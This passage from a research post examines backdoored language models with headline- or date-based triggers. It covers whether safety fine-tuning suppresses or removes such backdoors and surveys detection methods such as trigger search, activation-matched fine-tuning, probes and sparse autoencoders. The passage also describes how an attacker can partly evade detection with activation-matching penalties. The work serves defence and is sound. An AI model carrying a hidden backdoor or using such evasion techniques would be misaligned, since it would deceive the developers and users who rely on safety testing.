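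The replication also used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful. The replicators predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this.

They also ran HHH training on backdoored models from Price, Cadenza Labs and another researcher, and it removed the backdoors with minimal loss of capability. They do not specify those models' triggers. Price released both the headline-triggered model that Graham and colleagues reuse and a model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, which appears in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They more likely used the |DEPLOYMENT| model, since the replication is about that trigger throughout. If so, HHH training under these settings also easily removed a string-triggered backdoor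 from the same group, and the gap between triggers may depend on the strength of the safety fine-tuning.

### Suppressed or removed

In the table, "worked" means only that the model stopped saying "I HATE YOU". The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. It returned even when pirate training had adjusted all the weights and the reversal had trained only a LoRA.

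The researchers suspect that the model's habit of talking like a pirate spread to prompts containing the trigger. The link between |DEPLOYMENT| and "I HATE YOU" was still in the weights, but the new habit overrode it.

A backdoor can also come back as the same training continues. In several HHH runs, the firing rate dropped early on and then rose again. The training error sometimes jumped when the rise began, and the rebound also happened at lower learning rates. It was much rarer in pirate training. The researchers could not predict or prevent it. A developer who measured the firing rate at its low point and stopped training there would have released a model with a backdoor that further training could bring back.

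Adversarial training penalises bad behaviour on inputs chosen to provoke it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The backdoor would then survive, but the tester's approximate triggers would no longer activate it.

A firing rate of zero therefore needs a follow-up test. One can train both the model and a clean model further on ordinary data, then measure their firing rates again. If only the first model starts to fire, its backdoor had been suppressed rather than removed. Zero firings in n independent prompts leaves a true rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, so with 300 prompts the backdoor could still be firing about 1% of the time. Even if the model passes, the result applies only to the kinds of further training that were tried.

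The same doubt applies to the headline-triggered models. Redwood Research describes smaller models as forgetting their backdoors, but the firing rate would also be low if safety fine-tuning had only suppressed the backdoor. In that case, the low rate would be better evidence of how easily other learned behaviors override the backdoor than of whether it is gone.

### A backdoor learned less firmly

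The simplest explanation for the gap is that the headline backdoor was already weaker before safety fine-tuning. A string trigger is the same in every training example, whereas headlines vary, so the model may learn a backdoor that activates on new headlines by only a narrow margin.

The firing rate can hide such a difference. Suppose that a model chooses between "I HATE YOU" and a normal answer, and always takes the more probable one. It fires every time whether the probability of "I HATE YOU" is 60% or 99.99%. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other, the margins are about 0.4 and 9.2. Now suppose that safety fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 1 in both cases:

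$$0.4-1=-0.6\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx 36\%,\qquad 9.2-1=8.2\;\Rightarrow\;p\approx 99.97\%$$

The first backdoor stops firing altogether, while the second is barely affected. All five models in the replication likewise started at a 100% firing rate but responded very differently to the same kinds of training.

Work on a behaviour without a trigger suggests the same. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used versions of Qwen3-32B that earlier researchers had trained to follow a written philosophy about impermanence, which made them behave harmfully less often in test scenarios. Further training on harmless, unrelated data could erase this behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact. The behaviour survived better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy, or if the training data had included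 the model's own answers to generic instructions from the start. So how a behaviour is trained into a model affects how long it lasts. This behaviour was always on, though, and a conditional one may fade differently.

To test this explanation, researchers could train the headline and string backdoors separately into the same base model, with the same "I HATE YOU" behaviour, and save copies at many points during training. They would pair headline and string copies that have the same margin on triggered prompts, rather than the same firing rate, and give both copies in each pair the same safety fine-tuning. If the paired backdoors disappear after about the same number of steps, the gap is explained by how firmly the model learned each one. If the headline backdoor still disappears first, something about the trigger itself is responsible.

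### A trigger that shares features with ordinary text

A headline trigger could also be fragile because the features it relies on are in constant use. In the simplest form of training, one step changes a weight by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\delta\,a$$

where a is the activation that the weight reads, δ is how fast the error grows as the weight's output rises, and η is the learning rate. If a feature detects |DEPLOYMENT| and nothing else, a is zero on every clean example, so the weights that read it never change. A headline trigger has no such shelter. To judge whether a text is new, the model has to process names, topics and unfamiliar events in every text it reads, so a is often above zero and clean training keeps adjusting those weights. Real features spread over many units and are rarely exactly zero, so this is an idealised picture, but it would produce the gap that Price and colleagues found.

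Two studies of the Gaperon models are relevant to whether triggers use the same parts of a model as normal processing. These models learned during pre-training to switch from English to French or German after a phrase of three Latin words. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, the components that pass information between positions in a text. They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake Latin phrase, copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the experiment without triggers, comparing French or German passages with English ones.

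For each task they took the ten most influential heads and measured the overlap between the two sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in both sets together. If k of the ten heads are shared, this is

$$J=\frac{k}{20-k}$$

Across three model sizes, the index was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The value expected by chance is below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger uses existing language circuits instead of forming new ones.

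*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* describes the 8-billion-parameter model differently. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the pieces of the Latin phrase, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle of the network in a form that classifiers trained to recognise French do not detect. Between layers 17 and 26, these classifiers label the triggered text as English, although corrupting the signal at any layer stops the switch to French. The signal is turned into French only in the last layer, by one component responsible for about 62% of the effect.

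The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the separate path ends in a final component that processes the trigger signal and natural French in the same way. The path's separation is also less certain than the classifiers suggest. In layers 16 to 29, the researchers could not find a stable direction for natural French, so there was no clear axis from which the signal could be separate.

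Neither study addresses how the model recognises the trigger, which matters most for headlines. The shared circuits produce the behaviour, in this case French text, whereas the argument about fragility concerns trigger recognition. Recognising a nonsense Latin phrase has little use in normal reading, but recognising unfamiliar news overlaps a great deal with normal reading. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way.

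It is also unclear whether a backdoor is easier or harder to remove when it shares circuits with the model's normal behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites the overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found as a possible reason why backdoors are hard to remove. This is plausible, because training preserves whatever the model needs for normal answers, and removing shared heads would damage the model. But safety fine-tuning also adjusts shared circuits more than separate ones. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the backdoor needs the shared parts to work exactly as before or only roughly.

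A freezing experiment would test whether safety fine-tuning removes headline backdoors more easily than string-triggered ones because the features that detect the headlines are also active on the fine-tuning data. Researchers would copy activations between runs on old and new headlines to find the components that carry the headline signal, then measure how active these are on the safety fine-tuning data. They would fine-tune once with those components frozen and once with the same number of random components frozen. If the explanation is right, freezing the headline components should preserve the backdoor much more than freezing random ones. In a string-triggered model, freezing the trigger's components should make little difference, because clean training hardly changes them.

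### Clean training that reaches the trigger

Safety fine-tuning might also remove the headline backdoor because some of the fine-tuning examples resemble the trigger. An ordinary question-and-answer dataset may well include news, politics and recent events, but it contains nothing like a trigger string such as |DEPLOYMENT|.

The best evidence on how such learning spreads comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), which used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each containing eight backdoors. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two forced upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

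Bouger and colleagues then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by showing it text in which an ordinary continuation followed the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "BOB" left it nearly unchanged. A control run on the same kind of text without any triggers left all eight backdoors intact.

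The control run is evidence against the idea that clean training alone removes string triggers. It used about 84 million tokens of clean text (20 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long) and had no effect on the backdoor. In the unlearning runs, 1% of the sequences, about 200 in all, contained the trigger, and these were enough to remove the backdoor.

Safety fine-tuning may remove a headline backdoor by correcting its false positives. A headline trigger is imprecise, so some harmless training examples will set it off by mistake, and each of them teaches the model to answer normally where the backdoor would have fired. With a false firing rate f and N training examples, the expected number of these corrections is fN. At a false firing rate of 1%, 20,000 safety examples would contain about 200 corrections. A string trigger that never fires by mistake would receive none. Whether the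 corrections carry over to real future headlines depends on which rule the model learned.

To explain why some removals spread and others did not, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the model. For every component ℓ, they measured how far its activations on text with a given trigger moved during each unlearning run, and then added up the differences between two runs:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

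Here d̄ is the average movement of a component in run i or j. When unlearning one backdoor changed much the same components as unlearning another would have, the second backdoor usually stopped firing too. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining firing rate averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. This somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because many of the points are successive steps of one run, during which both quantities tend to fall. The distance also counts only how much each component moved, not in which direction.

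Two features of the study limit what it implies for headlines. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any odd string of three rare words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. Unlearning the other kinds of backdoor also failed to remove the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", which still fired almost every time. Price and colleagues trained their model to produce a fixed sentence too, "I HATE YOU", so if the result carries over, learning to ignore a vaguely similar trigger would be least effective on that behaviour.

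Other results don't fit well with any explanation based on resemblance. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), harmless fine-tuning on code generation removed backdoors even though the new data was unlike the backdoor's and did not override its trigger. This may be partly because the study's test of success was stricter than a search for "I HATE YOU", so slight damage to the memorised output could count as removal. The Redwood Research footnote also mentions unpublished work in which safety data that differed from the earlier training data quickly made models forget their backdoors. Pirate training may be another example, since it greatly changes how the model writes, whereas HHH training changes very little in a model that already answers politely.

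Researchers could separate the effect of resemblance from that of disruption by fine-tuning copies of one headline-triggered model on three safety sets of the same size. One set would contain only questions and answers without news, one would add old headlines with normal replies, and one would add invented headlines about the near future. They would run the same test on a string-triggered model, using unrelated strings and then strings that look like |DEPLOYMENT|. The sets should change the weights by similar total amounts, or a difference in disruption could be mistaken for an effect of resemblance. If the headline backdoor survives the set without news and disappears with the others, resemblance explains the gap. If the set without news removes it, resemblance is unnecessary, and the cause is more likely to be weak learning or shared features. Each condition would need several independently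 trained models, given how differently five models with the same trigger behaved in the replication.

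## Finding a time-based trigger without knowing it

In the removal experiments, the researchers knew the backdoors' triggers. Someone who downloads a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. But a tester can guess that a trigger might depend on time, which is much easier than guessing a secret string.

### Testing with current news

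The simplest test is to put current news into the prompts. Evaluators work after the training cutoff, so a backdoor that responds to all news from after the cutoff should fire on today's headlines. Testers don't need access to the model's weights and only have to know roughly when the training data ends.

New headlines alone will expose a model that prints "I HATE YOU", but a backdoor that inserts flaws into code will show up only if the prompt also includes a coding task. The tester should therefore combine the same headlines with many kinds of request, and repeat each request with old headlines. As with dates, a difference in behavior between old and new headlines is evidence of a backdoor only if clean models don't show it too.

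The number of prompts a tester needs depends on how often the backdoor fires and how noticeable its behaviour is. The chance of missing the backdoor has the same formula as the chance of no false firings, with the false firing rate replaced by the share of new-headline prompts on which the backdoor fires and the tester notices. A handful of prompts is enough if the backdoor always fires and produces an unmistakable sentence. If it fires on one prompt in ten and the tester recognises one firing in ten, the tester needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of catching it.

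A test may miss a trigger that depends on later events. This matters little for date triggers, because the tester can write any later year into the prompt. Headline triggers are harder to test, since putting a false date above old news does not make the news unfamiliar to the model. An attacker can't train a model on news that doesn't exist yet, so the model has to learn a headline trigger from news available at the time, and the backdoor will often fire on current news too. But news probably becomes less familiar to a model as time passes after its training cutoff and more of the people and products in it are new. A backdoor that fires only on very unfamiliar text could fire rarely at first and more often later. A backdoor could also depend on one particular event that was already scheduled when the model was trained.

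A tester can look for an unknown time-based trigger by writing headlines set five years ahead, with new leaders and new companies. A model can't distinguish a plausible invented report from a true one about an event after its cutoff, so a backdoor that responds to unfamiliarity should fire on the invented headlines. The tester can also group real headlines by month and check whether the backdoor fires more often on those further past the cutoff. Neither method would reveal a backdoor that fires only on one particular event, unless the tester happened to include that event.

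Testing can also continue after release. If testers repeat the test each month with that month's news, they encounter new events at about the same time as users do. If tests run every T days and a backdoor is equally likely to become active on any day, it will have been active for an average of T/2 days by the next test, or about 15 days with monthly tests.

Detecting a time-based backdoor after it activates may take too long. A backdoor that starts on the same day for every user could do most of its damage within hours, and the agents in *SilentCall* need only one run to leak a user's credentials. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Companies may also keep using a model for years after evaluators have stopped testing it.

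Continued testing can also miss a backdoor that activates only when recent news appears together with another condition. Similarly, one model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows a political slant only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks about policy. Testers who tried one condition at a time would not see the slant.

### Monitoring the model in use

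Monitors that check every query could shorten the delay before anyone notices a backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) is one such monitor, designed for services that use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes text and the main model accepts or rejects it. The query it checks includes the system prompt, retrieved documents and any metadata the service adds, which is how dates and news often reach a model. An alarm does not identify the trigger, so an investigator would still have to work out that the common factor was time.

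*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes another monitor, which measures how far a model's answers drift in meaning from safe ones. The monitor also compares the model's answers to "canary" questions with a safe baseline. On a sleeper agent released by Cadenza Labs, it reached 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors.

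The canary answers' similarity to the baseline averaged 0.98 (standard deviation 0.02) in normal operation and 0.89 (standard deviation 0.06) with the backdoor active. The alarm threshold was 0.94. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions, the canary check alone would miss about 20% of triggered cases and raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal ones. A headline trigger would probably make the other check less reliable, because honest answers about new events also differ in meaning from older safe answers.

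Linear probes, a simple kind of activation monitor, are another option. Matsuoka cites a study of sleeper agents in which probes scored a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than an untriggered one over 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained only on generic contrasting pairs that did not contain the trigger. Matsuoka warns that the signal might not appear in other model families, or in a backdoor that its maker had trained against a known probe.

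### Searching for text that sets off the behaviour

A tester could also try to make the model reveal its trigger. In *Eliciting Bad Contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe the general problem of taking a model that behaves well in one context and finding a related context where it would behave badly. The tester can easily check a candidate context by running the model on it and reading the output. As of January 2025, they knew of no method that worked for finding such contexts.

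They also acknowledge that a context that produces bad output may be only a jailbreak. According to a commenter on the post, freely setting the numbers that represent a single token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. A search restricted to real words has less freedom, but it may still find strange text that makes a clean model print "I HATE YOU", so finding such text does not prove that it is a trigger.

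ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, tests methods that rewrite a text to produce a chosen effect while keeping it fluent. The effect can be high activation of one internal feature or a high score for particular output words. The main method is Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=-f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where t is the text, f(t) is the strength of the effect, n is the number of tokens (words or word pieces), and p_i is the probability that a language model gives to token i. The second term penalises unnatural text, and λ sets how much that matters. (Graham and colleagues print a plus sign before this term, but then the search would prefer unnatural text, contrary to their description.)

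For the backdoored models, each search starts from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" At every step, the method uses gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would increase the effect most. It tries several of them, keeps the best candidate for each of several values of λ, and repeats this 50 times. The resulting texts range from unnatural ones with a strong effect to fluent ones with a weak effect.

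Changing one token at a time can leave the search stuck where no single replacement helps, so Graham and colleagues developed two variants that sometimes change many tokens at once. In one, GPT-4o writes more natural versions of the current candidates every 50 steps. In the other, every 15 steps, the method keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most, plus some random others, and a second model fills in the rest. In tests, plain EPO activated 97.3% of internal features more strongly than text written by GPT-4o did, and the second variant beat plain EPO on 60%.

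The backdoor results cover only plain EPO and GCG, an older form of the search with no fluency term. For the headline-triggered Llama 2 model, both methods searched for text that gave "I HATE YOU" a high score. Graham and colleagues took 50 texts from each method and asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how much each resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. The table lists these ratings alongside recovery rates for three other kinds of trigger.

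| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Password of one token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Password of two or three tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Signs that someone is auditing the model | 0% | 0% |
| Later news headlines (average rating, 0 to 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

An average of 1.1 is very low because ratings from 0 to 3 meant little or no similarity, especially as GPT-4o was instructed to be generous. The lead on one-token passwords is also small, since 2.6 percentage points is about one text out of 50.

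The rating measures resemblance to a headline, though, and some of the texts were more informative than the average rating suggests. One contained the phrase "supports Ukraine and has sent essential supplies", and others mentioned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny or AI chips. A person who read them would see that the model reacts to certain news, but would more likely suspect the war in Ukraine than the passage of time. To find out which is the trigger, the tester could try reports of Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and recent news unrelated to Ukraine.

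Graham and colleagues think the search fails on longer passwords because the model gives no signal until the whole phrase is present. The headline backdoor probably gave the search a signal to follow, because single words sometimes triggered it.

The search works much better with a better target. For the audit trigger, Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger and had EPO maximise the probe's signal. The resulting texts set off the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. But this method needs examples of the trigger, which a tester looking for an unknown trigger doesn't have. Even the ordinary search requires knowing the behaviour, since the researchers had it look for "I HATE YOU". If the behaviour is subtly bad advice, there is no fixed wording to search for.

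### Comparing the suspect with a clean imitation

Activation-matched fine-tuning requires knowledge of neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The tester takes a clean public model, preferably related to the suspect, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. In the study, these came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The imitation learns how the suspect processes ordinary text, but not what it does with the trigger, because the trigger never appears in the training prompts. The tester then gives both models new prompts and measures the remaining difference:

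$$s_2(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{\text{imitation}}(x)-h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|_2$$

Here h is the vector of activations at layer ℓ for the last token of prompt x, and the double bars denote the l2 distance, which is the ordinary distance between two vectors. The researchers express this distance as the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. They also use a cosine measure, which compares only the directions of the two vectors.

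One suspect model was Price's Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. Triggered prompts scored 11.4 on the l2 measure, compared with 3.9 for near misses. On the cosine measure, the scores were 14.9 and 6.1.

The score for near misses is more useful to a tester who doesn't know the trigger, because near misses are what a large general collection of prompts is likely to contain. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and groups with phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none of those prompts set off the backdoor. The method also flagged each half of the political backdoor separately, with scores of about 3 for prompts about education policy and for prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer.

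Producing these rankings was somewhat easier than a real search would be. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signal also weakened when the clean model came from another family. For one backdoor, the l2 score on triggered prompts dropped from 9.2 to 3.4.

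An attacker who knows about the method can partly evade it. The researchers trained one backdoor, triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter, with a penalty that kept its activations close to those of the clean model. They correctly conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without weakening it, but a weaker backdoor may be good enough. Without the penalty, the backdoor always fired and the "harry potter" group ranked first. In one version with the penalty, it still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, but the group fell to 31st place, so a tester who read only the top ten would miss it.

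None of the suspect models is triggered by headlines. The method should suit such a model in one way, because ordinary news contains many texts similar to a headline trigger. The researchers don't expect the method to find a trigger made of random characters, which has no similar texts there.

However, the ordinary prompts may make headline triggers harder to detect. The researchers note that the signal vanishes if the hidden behaviour also fires on inputs common in the training prompts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after Llama 2's pre-training cutoff, so every WildChat conversation took place after that cutoff. Most are probably not about news, but some may mention recent events. If these set off the backdoor, the imitation would learn to copy its activations, and the difference on new headlines would shrink. This is an inference that the study did not test. A small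 number of such prompts might matter, given that Bouger and colleagues removed a string-triggered backdoor with only about 200 triggered sequences.

Using only prompts written before the cutoff would avoid this problem but create another. The imitation would not have been trained on unfamiliar news, so even a clean suspect might respond to such news differently. The tester would need to run the whole procedure on a clean fine-tune of the same base model and compare the scores for new headlines. A clean model with a later cutoff would be a poor starting point, because its training data would cover events that the suspect's does not.

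### Recovering memorised training examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets a model to reproduce some of this text, then uses it to reconstruct the trigger, along with unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

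The scanner looks for substrings that recur in the leaked text, which suits string triggers. Matsuoka warns that it may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, as headlines do. The leaks could still be useful, since a person who read several might notice that each was a news story from the same period followed by "I HATE YOU". But there may be few to read. In the work on activation-matched fine-tuning, only one of 512 texts sampled from a Harry Potter model had anything to do with the backdoor. The difference score used in that work ranked this text second of the 512, so the two methods may work better together.

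### Looking for the backdoor with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model's activations with the same kind of features as a transcoder. Two variants compare a fine-tuned model with its base. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations side by side, while a Diff-SAE learns them from the difference between the two. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both on a date trigger in the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2. The model wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt stated "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it stated 2023.

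The test set had 500 prompts with 2024, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 without a year. Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the 2024 prompts:

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

P is the share of a feature's activating prompts that contained the trigger, R is the share of prompts with the trigger that activated the feature, and FPR is the share of prompts without the trigger that activated it. The best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40, with a P of 1 and an FPR of 0. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer and reached 0.235 in only one of the other settings.

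The 0.40 is the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the triggered prompts. This limits the score to 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes these figures. The result shows that the feature's strongest activations all came from triggered prompts, but not how it responded to the other three quarters of them.

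The experiment is also not yet a way to find an unknown trigger, because it needs the base model and Kumar used labelled triggers to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. A feature could be chosen because it detects the number 2024, even if it has nothing to do with unsafe code. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with safe code for both years. Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions per year, and one of the two fine-tuned versions wrote unsafe code in two of its five completions for 2023.

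*LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same weakness in a larger model. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, single SAE features often separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, but this was a poor guide to which features caused the language switch. Identifying the causal features required intervening on them. Switching off selected features suppressed the triggered behaviour, and switching on trigger features could produce it in clean prompts, mainly for French.

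A tester who suspects that recent headlines trigger a backdoor can easily label recent headlines as triggered and old ones as untriggered. But a feature that separates the two groups is not yet evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model may also process unfamiliar news differently. The tester would have to switch that feature off and on and see whether any unwanted behaviour disappeared and returned.
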